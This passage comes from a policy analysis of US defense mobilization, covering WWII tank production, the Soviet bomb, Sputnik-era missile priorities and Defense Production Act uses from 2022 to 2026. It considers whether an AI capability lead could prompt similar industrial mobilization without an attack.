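| Tanks produced | 331 | 4,052 | 24,997 | 29,497 |
| Cars sold | 3.7 million | 3.8 million | under 223,000 | 139 |
| Defense spending | $3.6 billion | $17.8 billion | $50–55 billion | about $80 billion |

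Tank production grew twelvefold in the year before the United States entered the war and sixfold in the year after, though the later increase was far larger in number, at about 21,000 tanks compared with 3,700. Total munitions output more than tripled between January and December 1941. Most of the figures come from Wanek, and the car sales for 1942 and 1943 come from San Jose State University's *U.S. Economic Productivity 1941-1944*.

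Much of the work behind the 1942 jump in production had begun long before the attack. The Army had only 28 tanks ready for combat in 1940, and nobody had ever mass-produced tanks. Knudsen asked Chrysler to design a new factory, the government paid for it, and construction of the Detroit Tank Arsenal began in September 1940. The building was finished in April 1941, and the plant was fully operational in early 1942. The arsenal and a second government-financed plant, run by Fisher Body, produced 40 percent of all American tanks during the war.

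If the government had waited until Pearl Harbor to start building the arsenal, on the same schedule, the building would have been ready around July 1942 and the plant fully operating around April 1943. By 1943 the country actually had more tank capacity than it needed, and it closed four of its 16 tank plants that year. By waiting, the country would have lost most of the arsenal's 1942 output, however readily voters and companies cooperated after the attack.

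Machine tools took six to 12 months to deliver, and Chrysler needed about 1,000 of them, plus 8,500 specialized fixtures, to begin making its first medium tank. The government bought tools in advance and kept a pool for contractors. Earlier planning also helped. More than 90 percent of the Army's negotiated ordnance contracts went to firms that officials had surveyed in the 1920s and 1930s.

Early orders could also be for the wrong weapon. Chrysler had barely started making the M3 tank when the Army declared it obsolete and replaced it with the M4. The factory was still valuable because Chrysler could change what it made there.

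This is strong evidence that public money can start a military buildout even if the country paying for it has not been attacked. Money was much less effective at converting factories that already had good customers. In October 1941, the car companies planned to do 62 percent of their defense work in new government-financed plants and 38 percent in converted ones. The government financed new plants partly because it could not get enough existing ones.

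The delay in limiting car production may also have slowed tank production later. In November 1942, more than 10,000 tanks were unfinished because there was not enough steel for their tracks. Wanek attributes the shortages partly to the government's reluctance to restrain civilian production in 1940 and 1941. They did less damage than they might have because the Army was already reducing the number of tanks it wanted.

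An AI lead of a few months is too short to build new plants at the pace of 1940, so a government trying to use that lead would depend on existing factories. Roosevelt's officials had the most trouble obtaining existing factories by negotiation, even when Germany occupied much of Europe.

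## The Soviet bomb and Sputnik as shocks without an attack

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949 and launched Sputnik in October 1957. Each event changed how Americans saw the balance of power without an attack, so both are closer to an AI surprise than the fall of France was. After the Soviet test, American officials planned a large military buildup, but President Truman did not fund it until North Korea invaded South Korea. After Sputnik, President Eisenhower sped up missile programs with money and priority orders but left civilian factories alone.

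### The end of the atomic monopoly

For four years after the Second World War, only the United States had atomic bombs. This is the nearest American precedent for a secure AI lead, and the government dismantled its wartime controls during those years. *A Little-known Bill of Great National Significance*, Bell's history of the Defense Production Act for the Army War College, reports that the government disbanded the War Production Board in November 1945 and then abolished price controls. Defense spending fell from about $83 billion in fiscal year 1945 to $9 billion in 1948. Americans were tired of war and would probably have demobilized anyway, but the monopoly made it easier for Truman to keep the army small.

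American intelligence had thought the Soviet Union would most likely have a bomb in 1953, but the first Soviet test came four years earlier, in 1949. The United States then had well over a hundred bombs, a large lead that was about to shrink. Many American officials fear being in the same position with AI.

Truman first strengthened the lead by approving more plants for making bomb material in October 1949 and ordering work on the hydrogen bomb on January 31, 1950. The same day, he told the secretaries of state and defense to reexamine the country's strategy in light of what the Soviets could now build. The result was Nitze's *United States Objectives and Programs for National Security* (1950), better known by its National Security Council file number, *NSC 68*.

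NSC-68 went to Truman in April. It estimated that the Soviet Union could have 200 atomic bombs by mid-1954 and called for a rapid buildup of American and allied forces before then. Secretary of State Dean Acheson said the paper was meant to "bludgeon the mass mind" of government. NSC-68 gave no cost estimate, but some of its drafters privately expected the buildup to cost around $40 billion a year, about three times defense spending at the time.

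Truman did not approve the program. He asked for cost estimates, and in May he told reporters that the next defense budget would be smaller. That month he also abolished the National Security Resources Board as a committee and gave its powers to its chairman. The board was supposed to plan industrial mobilization, but Bell writes that it never found a clear mission.

Nine months after the Soviet test, the government had a frightening forecast and a plan, but no money for the plan and no new law on production. The plan had stalled even though other events, including the communist victory in China in late 1949, had added to the alarm. Truman might eventually have accepted a smaller version, since Acheson was pressing for it, but nothing suggests that he was about to triple the budget or ration steel.

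### What the Korean War brought

North Korea invaded South Korea on June 25, 1950. On July 19 Truman asked Congress for money and for power over industry. In an address quoted by Blakemore, he said the country had to divert more of its capacity to defense, meaning "more steel, more aluminum, more of a good many things". Congress passed the Defense Production Act within weeks, and at the end of September Truman adopted NSC-68's conclusions as policy.

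He used the new powers lightly at first. Bell describes an agency to stabilize prices, a board to recommend wage policy and a decentralized mobilization effort with little authority. Shoppers hoarded food, and military production did not speed up much.

The change came when China entered the war in late November and drove American troops back. In December Truman declared a national emergency and created the Office of Defense Mobilization, led by Charles E. Wilson, the president of General Electric. Wilson oversaw 19 agencies with power over nearly every part of the economy.

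Even then, Wilson did not want to repeat the factory conversions of 1942. Planners intended to build new defense plants and leave the factories that made cars, refrigerators and televisions alone. Wilson told a radio audience that industry would make more cars in 1951 than it had in 1948. The government also strictly controlled prices and required approval for wage increases.

Shortages of copper, nickel, steel and aluminum soon forced it to go further. By the summer of 1951, the backlog for machine tools was 22 months. As in 1941, spending led to allocation, and Wilson's office revived a scheme from the Second World War that divided up steel, copper and aluminum. At first the scheme covered only military suppliers and left civilian firms to compete for the remainder. The civilian firms could not get enough, so Wilson extended the scheme to them.

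As a result, the military received $8 billion worth of goods in the second quarter of 1952, six times the rate of June 1950. Factories were making more than 800 military aircraft a month, three times as many as in 1950. Annual defense spending rose from $13.7 billion in the fiscal year that ended five days after the invasion to $52.8 billion three years later.

The fiscal 1950 defense budget was barely higher than the previous year's $13.2 billion, but Congress had largely settled it before the Soviet bomb test. Truman's plan for fiscal 1951 is better evidence of the bomb's effect, and it was also for about $13 billion.

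Much of the new money went toward preparing for a possible war with the Soviet Union rather than toward the fighting in Korea. The government's stockpile of strategic materials, for example, grew from $1.15 billion at the end of 1949 to $4.02 billion at the end of 1952. The Korean War had made possible much of what NSC-68 proposed.

The Soviet bomb led to a plan, the invasion of South Korea led to the money and the law granting production powers, and the Chinese offensive led Truman to use that law fully. By December 1950, American soldiers were dying in a war that was going badly. This fits the narrower claim that strong compulsion requires violence that Americans are drawn into, and it counts against the idea that a technical surprise is enough.

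The Soviet bomb still mattered, because it helped persuade Truman's advisers that Korea might be the start of a larger war. Without it, they might have asked only for what they needed to fight in Korea. An AI lead could similarly do little by itself but greatly enlarge the response to a later crisis, such as a blockade of Taiwan.

Eisenhower had campaigned against the controls, and his administration removed them in 1953, around the end of the war. In the Joint Committee on Defense Production's *Defense Production Act* (1965), the record of a congressional hearing, Commerce Secretary John Connor explained that the government had ended controls on the civilian economy but kept priority orders for defense work and rules that reserved some steel, copper and aluminum for it. The government was already routinely using the third grade of power and a mild form of the fourth when Sputnik flew.

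### The highest priority, before Sputnik

Eisenhower gave ballistic missiles priority two years before Sputnik. The National Security Council's *Intercontinental Ballistic Missile (ICBM) and Intermediate Range Ballistic Missile (IRBM) Programs* (1960) is a secret compilation of decisions by the president and his main security advisers. In September 1955 they concluded that the consequences would be grave if the Soviet Union had a working ICBM well before the United States did. Eisenhower made the American ICBM a research program "of the highest priority above all others", and in December he gave IRBMs the same status.

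When the order was issued, no Soviet ICBM had flown and the United States was at peace. The order is the best evidence from the period that a forecast can be enough to move a president, though it helped only a few weapons programs and required no sacrifice from consumers.

It was also unclear what the order would change. A 1955 State Department paper, *Memorandum From the Director of the Policy Planning Staff (Bowie)*, noted that about 180 other projects were already said to have the Pentagon's "highest priority". Overuse had ruined the A-1 ratings of 1941 in the same way. Bowie also passed on an estimate that bypassing routine approvals could save a year or more. When the Council discussed the order, according to minutes published by NASA, one member asked what "highest priority" meant, and Treasury Secretary George Humphrey said the country did not have to have the missile by the next year.

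Until Sputnik, the priority covered development but not large-scale production. In June 1957 Eisenhower reminded the Council that the need for a sound economy limited defense spending. To save money, he approved in August limiting IRBM production to the missiles the Pentagon needed for tests, cutting most IRBM overtime, and lowering the priority of Titan, the second of two ICBM designs.

According to National Security Council minutes of what appears to be the same meeting, Eisenhower thought the real bottleneck was "thinking out the problems", so more overtime would not help much. Allen Dulles, the director of central intelligence, said he had no evidence of anything new or dramatic in the Soviet missile program. A few weeks later the Soviet Union successfully tested an ICBM, and in October a rocket of the same type carried Sputnik into orbit.

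Eisenhower's reasoning may lead to the opposite conclusion for AI. If AI systems could work out the problems in weeks, priority orders would be more useful than they were in 1957.

### What the Gaither committee wanted

Before Sputnik, Eisenhower asked a committee of outside experts, led by the lawyer H. Rowan Gaither, to study shelters against nuclear attack. The committee widened the study and reported in November 1957, a month after the launch. It warned that American bombers would soon be vulnerable to a surprise missile attack. It recommended raising the planned number of ICBMs from 80 to 600 and of IRBMs from 60 to 240, protecting the bomber bases, and building fallout shelters across the country.

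The committee put the cost at about $44 billion over five years, roughly half of it for shelters. This was nearly $9 billion a year on top of existing plans, or about a fifth of the 1957 defense budget. The increase during the Korean War was far larger.

Eisenhower refused the national shelter program and most of the extra missiles. He believed a contest with the Soviet Union could last for decades and that heavy permanent spending would damage the economy and bring government controls he disliked. He also thought American bombers were enough to deter an attack in the meantime.

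Eisenhower had a further reason that he could not give in public without admitting to secret flights over Soviet territory. American U-2 spy planes had been photographing the Soviet Union since July 1956 and had found no sign of a large missile force. The flights covered only part of the country, so the photographs gave him grounds for doubt but not proof.

Even the US Air Force, which would have operated the ICBMs, did not want to rush. *ICBM Force Objectives*, its February 1958 memo, cited the committee's figure of 600. But planners also wanted to avoid taking "unduly large sums of money and manpower" from bombers until they were confident that missiles were reliable and accurate.

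Some of the committee's ideas survived. *Briefing Note for the 353d NSC Meeting by Cutler* (Cutler, 1958) shows that the Pentagon was about to present recommendations on strengthening bomber bases and defending them against missiles. Eisenhower raised the planned ICBM force from 13 squadrons to 20 in December 1958, and to 27 in January 1960. Over the same period he increased the number of authorized Polaris submarines, which carried nuclear missiles, from five to 12. With roughly nine or ten missiles to a squadron, 27 squadrons meant about 250 ICBMs, well under half of what the committee had wanted.

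### What Sputnik changed instead

The United States responded to Sputnik mostly with money and new institutions. In January 1958 Eisenhower asked Congress for about $1.3 billion in extra defense funds for that fiscal year. In February the Pentagon set up the Advanced Research Projects Agency, or ARPA, to manage ambitious research that the rival services might otherwise neglect. In September Eisenhower signed the National Defense Education Act, which provided about $1 billion over four years for student loans and for teaching science, mathematics and languages. NASA, the civilian space agency, opened in October.

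Total defense spending rose only 6 percent in three years, from $45.4 billion in fiscal year 1957 to $48.1 billion in 1960. It had risen 285 percent in the three years after North Korea's invasion. As a share of output, defense spending fell from about 10 percent to 9 between 1957 and 1960 because the economy grew faster. The government was already spending heavily in 1957, so it had less need of a large increase than in 1950.

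The alarm also faded quickly. Time's *Retreat from Pessimism* describes how Representative George Mahon, who led a subcommittee on defense spending, changed his mind after closed Pentagon briefings on missile progress and came out "frankly encouraged". AIA's *1958 Annual Report* (1958) says the aircraft industry trade association's fiscal year began amid "national alarm" and ended much more optimistically, with American satellites in orbit and two IRBMs in production. Alarm over AI might last longer if new models kept renewing it, but a government that needed two years to convert factories could not count on the public staying frightened that long.

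### DX ratings for missiles and Apollo

The government used compulsion after Sputnik, in the form of priority orders. In January 1958 Eisenhower extended the highest priority from missile research to "achieving operational capability", which meant getting the missiles into service. But he insisted on specifically approving the size of any missile purchases, according to National Security Council minutes.

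The records connect this status to the Defense Production Act. Bell writes that Eisenhower used the DX rating, the highest under Title I, for IRBMs, ICBMs and satellites. While explaining Title I in another hearing record, the Joint Committee on Defense Production's *Defense Production Act* (1967), the chairman said the president had chosen the same three groups of programs for preference over other defense work. The 1955 decision does not mention a DX rating, so the formal rating's start date is less certain.

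The table lists the main decisions.

| Date | Programs | What the top priority covered |
|---|---|---|
| September 1955 | ICBM | Development |
| December 1955 | IRBM added | Development |
| January 1958 | Atlas and Titan ICBMs, Thor and Jupiter IRBMs, Polaris, missile defense, satellites | Development and entry into service |
| April 1959 | Project Mercury, the first American crewed spacecraft | DX rating |
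| August 1959 | Minuteman ICBM added, Thor and Jupiter dropped | Development and entry into service |
| April 1962 | Apollo moon program | DX rating, for development and operation |

The August 1959 change shows officials trying to keep the priority list short. Defense Secretary Neil McElroy recommended removing Thor and Jupiter because they no longer needed special help (Boggs 1959, *Memorandum From Boggs to the NSC*). But he also wanted top priority for Minuteman before anyone had decided to produce it.

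NASA asked for the top priority rating, DX, for Project Mercury in November 1958, but Mercury got only a DO rating and had to wait behind the missile programs for electronics and other parts. By March 1959 there were shortages, and the main contractor was warning of delays, according to *Brickbat Priority*, a chapter in a NASA history. Eisenhower approved a DX rating on April 27. The chapter suggests that the new rating probably helped more by raising Mercury's prestige with industry and the military than by excusing NASA from seeking the lowest bidder on every major item.

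President Kennedy gave Apollo the highest national priority rating on April 11, 1962, according to NASA's chronology *The Apollo Spacecraft*. The JFK Library holds the order, *Assignment of Highest National Priority to the APOLLO Manned Lunar Landing Program* (1962). One copy went to the secretary of commerce, whose department ran the priority system. Kennedy had therefore, in peacetime, used the strongest kind of priority order for a civilian project whose main purpose was to overtake a rival.

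Apollo still depended much more on money than on orders. Robert Seamans, then a senior NASA official, recalled in an account published by NASA that the agency's 1962 budget rose from $1.1 billion to $1.8 billion and that Congress provided $3.7 billion for 1963. When Kennedy asked about landing on the moon sooner, NASA's leaders resisted requesting more money, partly because they did not think the agency could grow faster efficiently.

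Priority orders sometimes hurt other customers. Bell describes a company called Elser that had contracts to build elevators for missile silos and for a veterans' agency building. Elser put the silos first and did not finish the other job. The agency tried to recover its losses but dropped the case because the Act protects firms that obey priority orders.

A late elevator is a small burden compared with having no new cars at all. The missile orders mostly went to firms that wanted the work and hired people to do it. Boeing had nearly 12,000 people working on Minuteman by the beginning of 1960, according to the National Park Service. Reluctant firms were a bigger problem during the Vietnam War, when clothing companies did not want to interrupt civilian production. According to the 1967 hearing record, the government issued 29 directives ordering firms to make uniforms. Those companies already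 made clothes, so they did not have to convert to a different kind of production.

DX ratings are now a permanent part of peacetime defense. A Department of Defense list (2022) includes the Minuteman III and Trident missiles, the B-2 bomber and three presidential helicopters. A president who wanted to give an AI-designed weapon priority over other orders would have many precedents that did not require an attack on the United States.

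None of these programs led to controls on civilian production, partly because the Korean War buildup had already increased supplies. In the late 1950s, the Special Stockpile Advisory Committee reported to the head of the Office of Defense Mobilization that new production and $7.35 billion of government inventories had almost eliminated the danger of the raw material shortages that had slowed earlier mobilizations. If data centers had already bought up the transformers and chips, an AI-driven weapons program would begin without such a reserve and be more likely to need allocation.

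The other reason was policy. Connor told Congress in 1965 that the government would control civilian industry only if it had no other way to meet defense needs.

Missiles took years to build even with top priority. The State Department's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 443d NSC Meeting* records that Thor and Jupiter became operational about three years after development began, and Atlas about four and a half years after it received the highest priority. Time's *The Second Generation* reported that in early 1958 the Pentagon hoped to have its first 50 to 60 Minutemen in place by July 1962. All these schedules were several times longer than the current American lead in AI.

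### The missile gap

After Sputnik, many Americans believed that the Soviet Union was building ICBMs much faster than the United States. Intelligence estimates that projected hundreds of Soviet missiles within a few years supported this belief in a "missile gap," and Kennedy campaigned on it in 1960. According to PopMatters' *The Missile Next Door*, reviewers of a display of American missiles that September joked that the Russians might be ahead in missiles but not in showing them to the public.

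The missile gap was in America's favor. By September 1961, after new satellite photographs, American intelligence estimated that the Soviet Union had only 10 to 25 ICBM launchers, and the true number was probably lower. In October a senior Pentagon official said publicly that American nuclear forces were stronger. The buildup continued anyway, and the Minuteman force eventually reached 1,000 missiles.

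In one sense, perception mattered more than the actual balance. A mistaken fear helped elect a president and added to support for more missiles, and correcting the mistake did not reverse the buildup. But even this fear did not lead to rationing or bans on civilian goods. The president's own perception also mattered. Eisenhower doubted the missile gap and controlled the missile orders, so he could resist a frightened public for three years, though doing so was politically damaging.

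A president facing an AI race might have weaker grounds for resisting. Satellites can photograph data centers but can't show what a secret model can do, so officials could easily overestimate the rival. They could also overestimate their own lead and feel less urgency than the facts justified.

### Who mobilizes when one side is ahead

The Soviet bomb is a closer match than Sputnik for an American AI lead that China is narrowing. After the Soviet test, Truman expanded the nuclear program itself and held off on the plan for wider rearmament. A president today might likewise give data centers priority over drones.

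The American atomic monopoly before 1949 is an even closer match for a secure lead, and the Soviet Union mobilized hardest in response. In August 1945, two weeks after Hiroshima, Joseph Stalin set up a special committee to build a Soviet bomb. The committee could commandeer factories, scientists and prison labor, and it built one in four years of peacetime. Stalin did not need a vote or the consent of factory owners, so his example cannot show what a democracy would do, but it is some evidence that Beijing would mobilize before Washington.

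## Uses of the Defense Production Act since 2022

Since 2022, presidents have used the Defense Production Act to support supplies of baby formula, heat pumps, weedkiller, coal power and oil. None of these uses followed an attack on the United States. Most relied on public money (the second grade of power) or priority orders (the third), and the sums were small. Only one company received a production order with "allocation" in its title, and it had requested the order.

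### Ratings by the million

The most common use of the Act, placing priority ratings on government contracts, attracts almost no attention. The Government Accountability Office's *Defense Production Act* (2025) counts more than 2.5 million ratings between fiscal years 2018 and 2024. The Pentagon placed about 2.1 million of them, because it rates every procurement contract it signs. The Department of Energy placed another 412,000, all but four through its nuclear weapons agency. Other agencies placed the remaining 1,600 or so, fewer than one in 1,500 of the total.

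Contracts for AI-designed drones would carry a priority rating, but an ordinary rating would give the drones no advantage over other weapons, whose contracts are also rated. Rated orders competed with each other during the pandemic, when more than ten companies holding them sought the same scarce fabric for masks and ventilators. Federal agencies had to start meeting to discuss how their ratings would affect suppliers.

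The Energy Department's August 2026 directive, *Priorities and Allocation Program*, covers use of the Act in "both non-emergency and emergency conditions".

The auditors also found that nobody knows how much the ratings affect other customers. Agencies can generally track the ratings they place, but they can't see whether a company had to delay unrated orders to fill a rated one. Because the delays for civilian buyers may be long or negligible, the 2.5 million ratings are poor evidence that the public would accept a painful priority order.

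### Infant formula

In 2022 Abbott, a major producer of infant formula, recalled some of its products and shut a large factory in Sturgis, Michigan, after reports linked the products to illnesses and deaths among babies. Formula ran short across the country. On May 18, President Biden determined in the White House's *Memorandum on the Delegation of Authority Under the Defense Production Act* (2022) that the ingredients of infant formula met the scarcity and hardship tests in section 101(b).

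The Congressional Research Service's *Use of Defense Production Act Authorities* notes that the Act does not mention food supply chains. Biden nevertheless gave the health secretary power over the distribution of infant formula ingredients, including in the civilian market. In principle, the government could have rationed them.

For infant formula, the Biden administration used only priority orders, which suppliers must fill before other orders. Four days after the determination, it authorized two manufacturers to place them, according to the White House's *President Biden Announces First Two Infant Formula Defense Production Act Authorizations* (2022). Abbott could place them for materials such as sugar and corn syrup, and Reckitt, which made the Mead Johnson brands, for filters and other single-use supplies. Congress did not need to provide money for the orders, because the companies were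 buying the goods themselves.

The White House expected Abbott to quickly increase production by a third. Suppliers had been limiting Abbott to 75 percent of its normal amount of these ingredients, and the estimate seems to come from the one-third increase needed to return to 100 percent. That estimate would hold only if nothing else limited production. One expert quoted by Fortune (2022) warned that shortages of packaging and transport could still delay the increase.

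Experts also told Fortune that formula flown in from abroad would probably reach the shelves sooner. When the administration authorized a third set of priority orders, a health official, Dawn O'Connell, said the first two were "already making a positive impact on overall production". The statement, published by the American Presidency Project, gave no figure. The orders probably helped, but their effect is hard to separate from that of the imports.

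For an AI buildout, the case is better evidence about the threshold for invoking the act than about the results of using it. A president found, in peacetime, that baby formula ingredients were scarce, critical and essential to the national defense. A finding that drone motors meet the same standard would be easier to defend.

### Heat pumps, and the transformers that had to wait

In June 2022 President Biden signed five determinations under Title III covering solar panel parts, transformers and other grid equipment, heat pumps, insulation, and equipment for making and using hydrogen. A determination authorizes spending but does not provide funds. Two months later, the Inflation Reduction Act provided $500 million for Defense Production Act programs, and half of it went to heat pumps.

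The Energy Department announced the first awards, worth $169 million, in November 2023, 17 months after the determination. In February 2024 it announced another $63 million. CleanTechnica's *Trump Dumps On Heat Pumps, But They're Coming Anyways* (2025) reported a further $85 million that fall. These total $317 million, more than the program's $250 million, so at least two of the figures must overlap. The February figure may have been an offer of funding that the fall awards then exceeded, since $169 million and $85 million add up to $254 million, close to the program's total.

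By November 2024, two and a half years after President Biden declared heat pumps essential to national defense, the Energy Department had made 12 heat pump investments and completed none of them, according to the Government Accountability Office. President Trump took office two months later. The Federation of American Scientists' *One Year into the Trump Administration* calculated that his Energy Department canceled $2.5 billion in awards funded by the Inflation Reduction Act, mainly because they did not fit its priorities. That total doesn't show how many of the heat pump projects survived.

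The other four determinations had even less effect. Through fiscal year 2024, the Energy Department made Title III investments only in heat pumps. Biden had named transformers in June 2022, when the AI boom had barely begun. His finding had produced no visible results for them by April 2026, when Trump named them again and described the supply of grid equipment as "dangerously limited".

The delay was not unusual. Pentagon officials told the auditors that obtaining a presidential determination alone takes six to 12 months. A government trying to use a seven-month AI lead could lose all of it waiting for the determination, unless the president waived the requirement. Presidents issued four broad waivers between fiscal years 2018 and 2024, so this delay is easy to avoid, but finding the money and building the factory are harder.

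### Minerals and weedkiller

In March 2025 Trump invoked Title III in an executive order to increase domestic mineral production. The best-known result is the Pentagon's investment in MP Materials, which mines rare earths, the metals used in strong magnets for motors and missiles. *Trump Wields Defense Production Act to Promote Fossil Fuels* (Dodge and Tucker, 2026) reports that the administration relied on wording in Title III that permits investments "without regard to the limitations of existing law". This wording let the administration bypass the usual procurement and contracting rules.

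The Pentagon has also bought shares in several important suppliers. In *Assessing the Legal Bases for the Defense Department's Equity Stakes*, Press (2026) argues that the Pentagon never stated its legal authority for these purchases and that the likely justifications fail. A government that wanted to control a drone maker might buy shares with the company's consent before it considered seizure, though the law on such purchases is unsettled.

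In the White House's *Promoting the National Defense by Ensuring an Adequate Supply of Elemental Phosphorus*, signed on February 18, 2026, Trump found that phosphorus and glyphosate-based weedkillers met the criteria in section 101(b), which Biden had used for infant formula. He described their production as central to economic and national security. According to Farm Policy News' *Trump Signs Order Protecting Glyphosate, Phosphorus Production* (2026), the order lets the Department of Agriculture direct production and, if necessary, control distribution. It also gives legal immunity to producers that follow the department's directions.

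The Agriculture Department had reported no priority ratings between 2018 and 2024. The order gave it the legal basis to manage the whole market in a common farm chemical, and left the agriculture secretary to decide whether to use that authority. The immunity may have mattered to the producers at least as much as the prospect of receiving orders.

### Energy money in 2026

ENR's *Trump Taps Defense Production Act to Address Grid Equipment, Energy Project Bottlenecks* describes the energy determinations that Trump issued in April 2026. They covered grid equipment, natural gas, petroleum and large energy projects. The last category included engineering, buying sites and obtaining permits. Trump concluded that private companies would not provide enough capacity in time and that the shortfalls could "severely impair national defense capability", which is the standard for a waiver.

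These determinations are the closest any recent use of Title III has come to the AI buildout. ENR cites data centers as one reason electricity demand is rising so fast. But the determinations came with no projects or funding. The war with Iran was also disrupting oil supplies at the time, and concern about oil alone would have been reason to sign most of them.

The money came from $1 billion that Congress put into the Act's fund in July 2025, available until September 30, 2027. Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026) lists the main commitments up to October 22, and CBS News' *Trump to use the Defense Production Act to boost U.S. gas* reports another that Trump announced that day.

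| Project | Amount |
|---|---|
| Upgrades to 13 coal-fired power plants | up to $425 million |
| Gasoline and diesel production | $150 million |
| Coal export terminal in Oakland, California | up to $75 million |
| Transmission lines in Virginia and West Virginia | up to $50 million |
| Constitution Pipeline, from Pennsylvania to New York | $42 million |

If the fuel money comes out of the same fund, these commitments total $742 million, about three-quarters of the fund. The largest share goes to keeping old power plants running, which can be quicker than building new ones. This may help data centers indirectly by leaving more electricity for everyone. The transmission project should add about 290 megawatts of capacity over two years, less than a third of the power used by the computing equipment at a single AI site, Colossus 2.

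It is too early to judge results. Experts doubted that the fuel money would help, according to CBS News, and New York officials have opposed the pipeline. Roll Call reported that the administration announced several of the projects beside Republican candidates in contested races, weeks before the midterm elections. Those announcements make the national defense finding look more like a formality, though they don't prove the projects are useless.

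### The company that asked for an order

The most forceful use of the Act's production powers in this period involved Sable Offshore, a Houston oil company. Sable owned offshore platforms near Santa Barbara and a pipeline that had been shut since it spilled oil onto California beaches in 2015. State agencies were blocking a restart. Sable's entire business depended on getting the oil to market, and Dodge and Tucker report that its market value had fallen from about $3.2 billion in July 2025 to about $600 million.

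In December 2025, Sable wrote to the Energy Department to ask for an order under the Act. On March 3, 2026, the Justice Department argued in *Preemptive Effect of Defense Production Act Order on State Law* that such orders can override state law. Ten days later, Energy Secretary Chris Wright issued the *Pipeline Capacity Prioritization and Allocation Order*. He directed Sable to start moving oil immediately, to accept contracts for as much as the pipeline could carry, and to keep going until conditions changed. He also directed its customers to use the pipeline in preference to trucks or ships.

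Sable restarted the day after the order, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *Trump orders restart of California offshore oil transport* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *Sable Restarts California Oil Sales, Sends Crude to Chevron* (2026) reported that the company was selling crude to Chevron by March 30. The Energy Department estimated in *Secretary Wright Directs Sable Offshore to Restore the Santa Ynez Unit* that the site could produce about 50,000 barrels a day, which would increase California's oil output by 15 percent.

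In no other case has the Act produced so much so soon. But the pipeline already existed and its owner was eager to run it, so the order had to remove a legal obstacle but did not have to create any capacity. California makes a similar point in its lawsuit, *State of California v. Wright*. The state argues that Sable was short of capital, desperate for revenue and unhappy with the pace of approvals, and therefore asked Wright to order it to do what it already wanted to do.

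California was the unwilling party, which could matter for a military buildout. A data center developer, or a company that wanted to build a drone plant or a power station to run it, might ask for an order under the Act, hoping to avoid state permits. The courts have not settled whether this is lawful, but Farah (2026) reports in *Court allows Sable Offshore to keep carrying oil* that on August 19, Judge Stephen Wilson upheld the use of the Act against state law and transferred oversight of the restart to a federal agency, ending the state's veto.

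A second federal judge, Dolly Gee, had read the Act more narrowly in July. She dismissed Sable's claim in a related case against Santa Barbara County because the company had not identified any existing contracts that would have to wait behind the prioritized ones. *Feds Gain Ground In Energy Permit Turf War With States* (Goldberg, 2026) quotes legal experts who could not recall any federal appeals court ruling on the question. California appealed Wilson's decision immediately, and the government's response was due on October 16.

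### Munitions and the 2027 request

Most of the cases so far have little to do with weapons. Between fiscal years 2018 and 2024, agencies made 222 Title III investments worth about $3.2 billion. Missiles and munitions received $247 million of that, slightly less than heat pumps. Trump made a new finding for munitions in June 2026, after the United States went to war with Iran. Officials have also reportedly talked with carmakers about weapons work. Such talks don't require the Act's compulsory powers, and William Knudsen's talks with carmakers in April 1941 produced no firm plan for converting their plants.

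The budget is a better sign of a change in scale. The Pentagon asked for about $30.4 billion under the Act for fiscal year 2027. According to the Congressional Research Service, the request includes $6.8 billion for critical chemicals, $6.4 billion for strategic materials, and $5.6 billion for missile and munitions production. The munitions item is nearly 23 times what the Act's investments had provided for that purpose over seven years, and would pay for 14 of the $400 million drone plants used as an example earlier.

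Congress had appropriated at least $13.1 billion for the Act since fiscal year 2020, so the request for one year is more than twice the total for the previous seven. The past total also overstates how much Congress will pay for factories when there is no emergency. Here are the main laws that provided the money.

| Law | Amount |
|---|---|
| American Rescue Plan, 2021 (pandemic) | $10 billion |
| CARES Act, 2020 (pandemic) | $1 billion |
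| Budget reconciliation law, 2025 | $1 billion |
| Ukraine supplemental, 2022 | $600 million |
| Inflation Reduction Act, 2022 | $500 million |

The two pandemic laws provided $11 billion. The other three provided $2.1 billion, including $600 million that Congress approved because of the war in Ukraine. Much of the pandemic money can't have gone into new factories, since the auditors counted less than $1 billion of Title III investments in pandemic response and public health through 2024.

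The new request would therefore break with the past if Congress granted it, and it would need no production orders. But the request is evidence only of what the Pentagon wants after a war, so it can't show that an AI lead would have led the Pentagon to ask for as much.

### Which of these cases happened in peacetime

The war with Iran, which began on February 28, 2026, separates earlier uses of the Act from later ones. The United States was fighting, although nobody had attacked its territory, and the war affected both oil supplies and the demand for missiles.

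| Case | Peacetime? | Who had to give something up |
|---|---|---|
| Formula, May 2022 | Yes | Possibly other buyers of the ingredients |
| Heat pumps, June 2022 | Yes | Taxpayers |
| Minerals, March 2025 | Yes | Taxpayers |
| Phosphorus and weedkiller, February 2026 | Yes, by ten days | Nobody, unless officials use the powers |
| Sable pipeline, March 2026 | Partly | California's regulators |
| Energy determinations, April 2026 | Partly | Taxpayers, once funding followed |
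| Munitions, June 2026 | No | Taxpayers, if Congress pays |

Russia was at war with Ukraine in 2022, but American troops were not fighting there, and the infant formula shortage was unrelated to the war.

The Sable order is the hardest to classify. Oil & Gas Journal links it to American operations in Iran, and Wright emphasized fuel for military bases on the West Coast. But the company had asked for the order more than two months before the war. In the order, Wright relied on the national energy emergency that Trump had declared in January 2025 and did not mention Iran. The war probably made the order easier to defend and may have led Wright to issue it sooner, but it does not seem to have been the original reason.

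The April determinations are similar, since they built on the same emergency and addressed equipment shortages that had lasted for years. The munitions finding, by contrast, fits the view that violence moves governments to act, and it should not count as evidence that a peacetime AI lead would be enough to trigger wartime production powers.

Besides the wartime cases, presidents of both parties have invoked the Act in four peacetime cases. Those who think only an attack would trigger wartime production powers therefore can't rely on a general reluctance to invoke the Act. They have to argue that the reluctance begins at a higher grade.

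### A general tool or an industrial policy

The breadth of these uses has drawn criticism from people who disagree on most other issues. Grabow, writing for Cato in October 2026, calls the Act a "general-purpose tool of presidential economic intervention". The list of goods supports his description, since it is hard to think of a principle other than presidential preference that makes heat pumps essential to national defense under one president and coal plants essential under the next.

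Dodge and Tucker come from the opposite side, writing for the Roosevelt Institute, a progressive research group. They suspect that the Sable order was a favor to a campaign donor, but they still think giving up the Act would be "a short-sighted mistake" because the country will face crises for which it needs a flexible way to direct industry. They consider the Act one of the government's most powerful tools of industrial policy and think the government should respond to bad uses by using it better.

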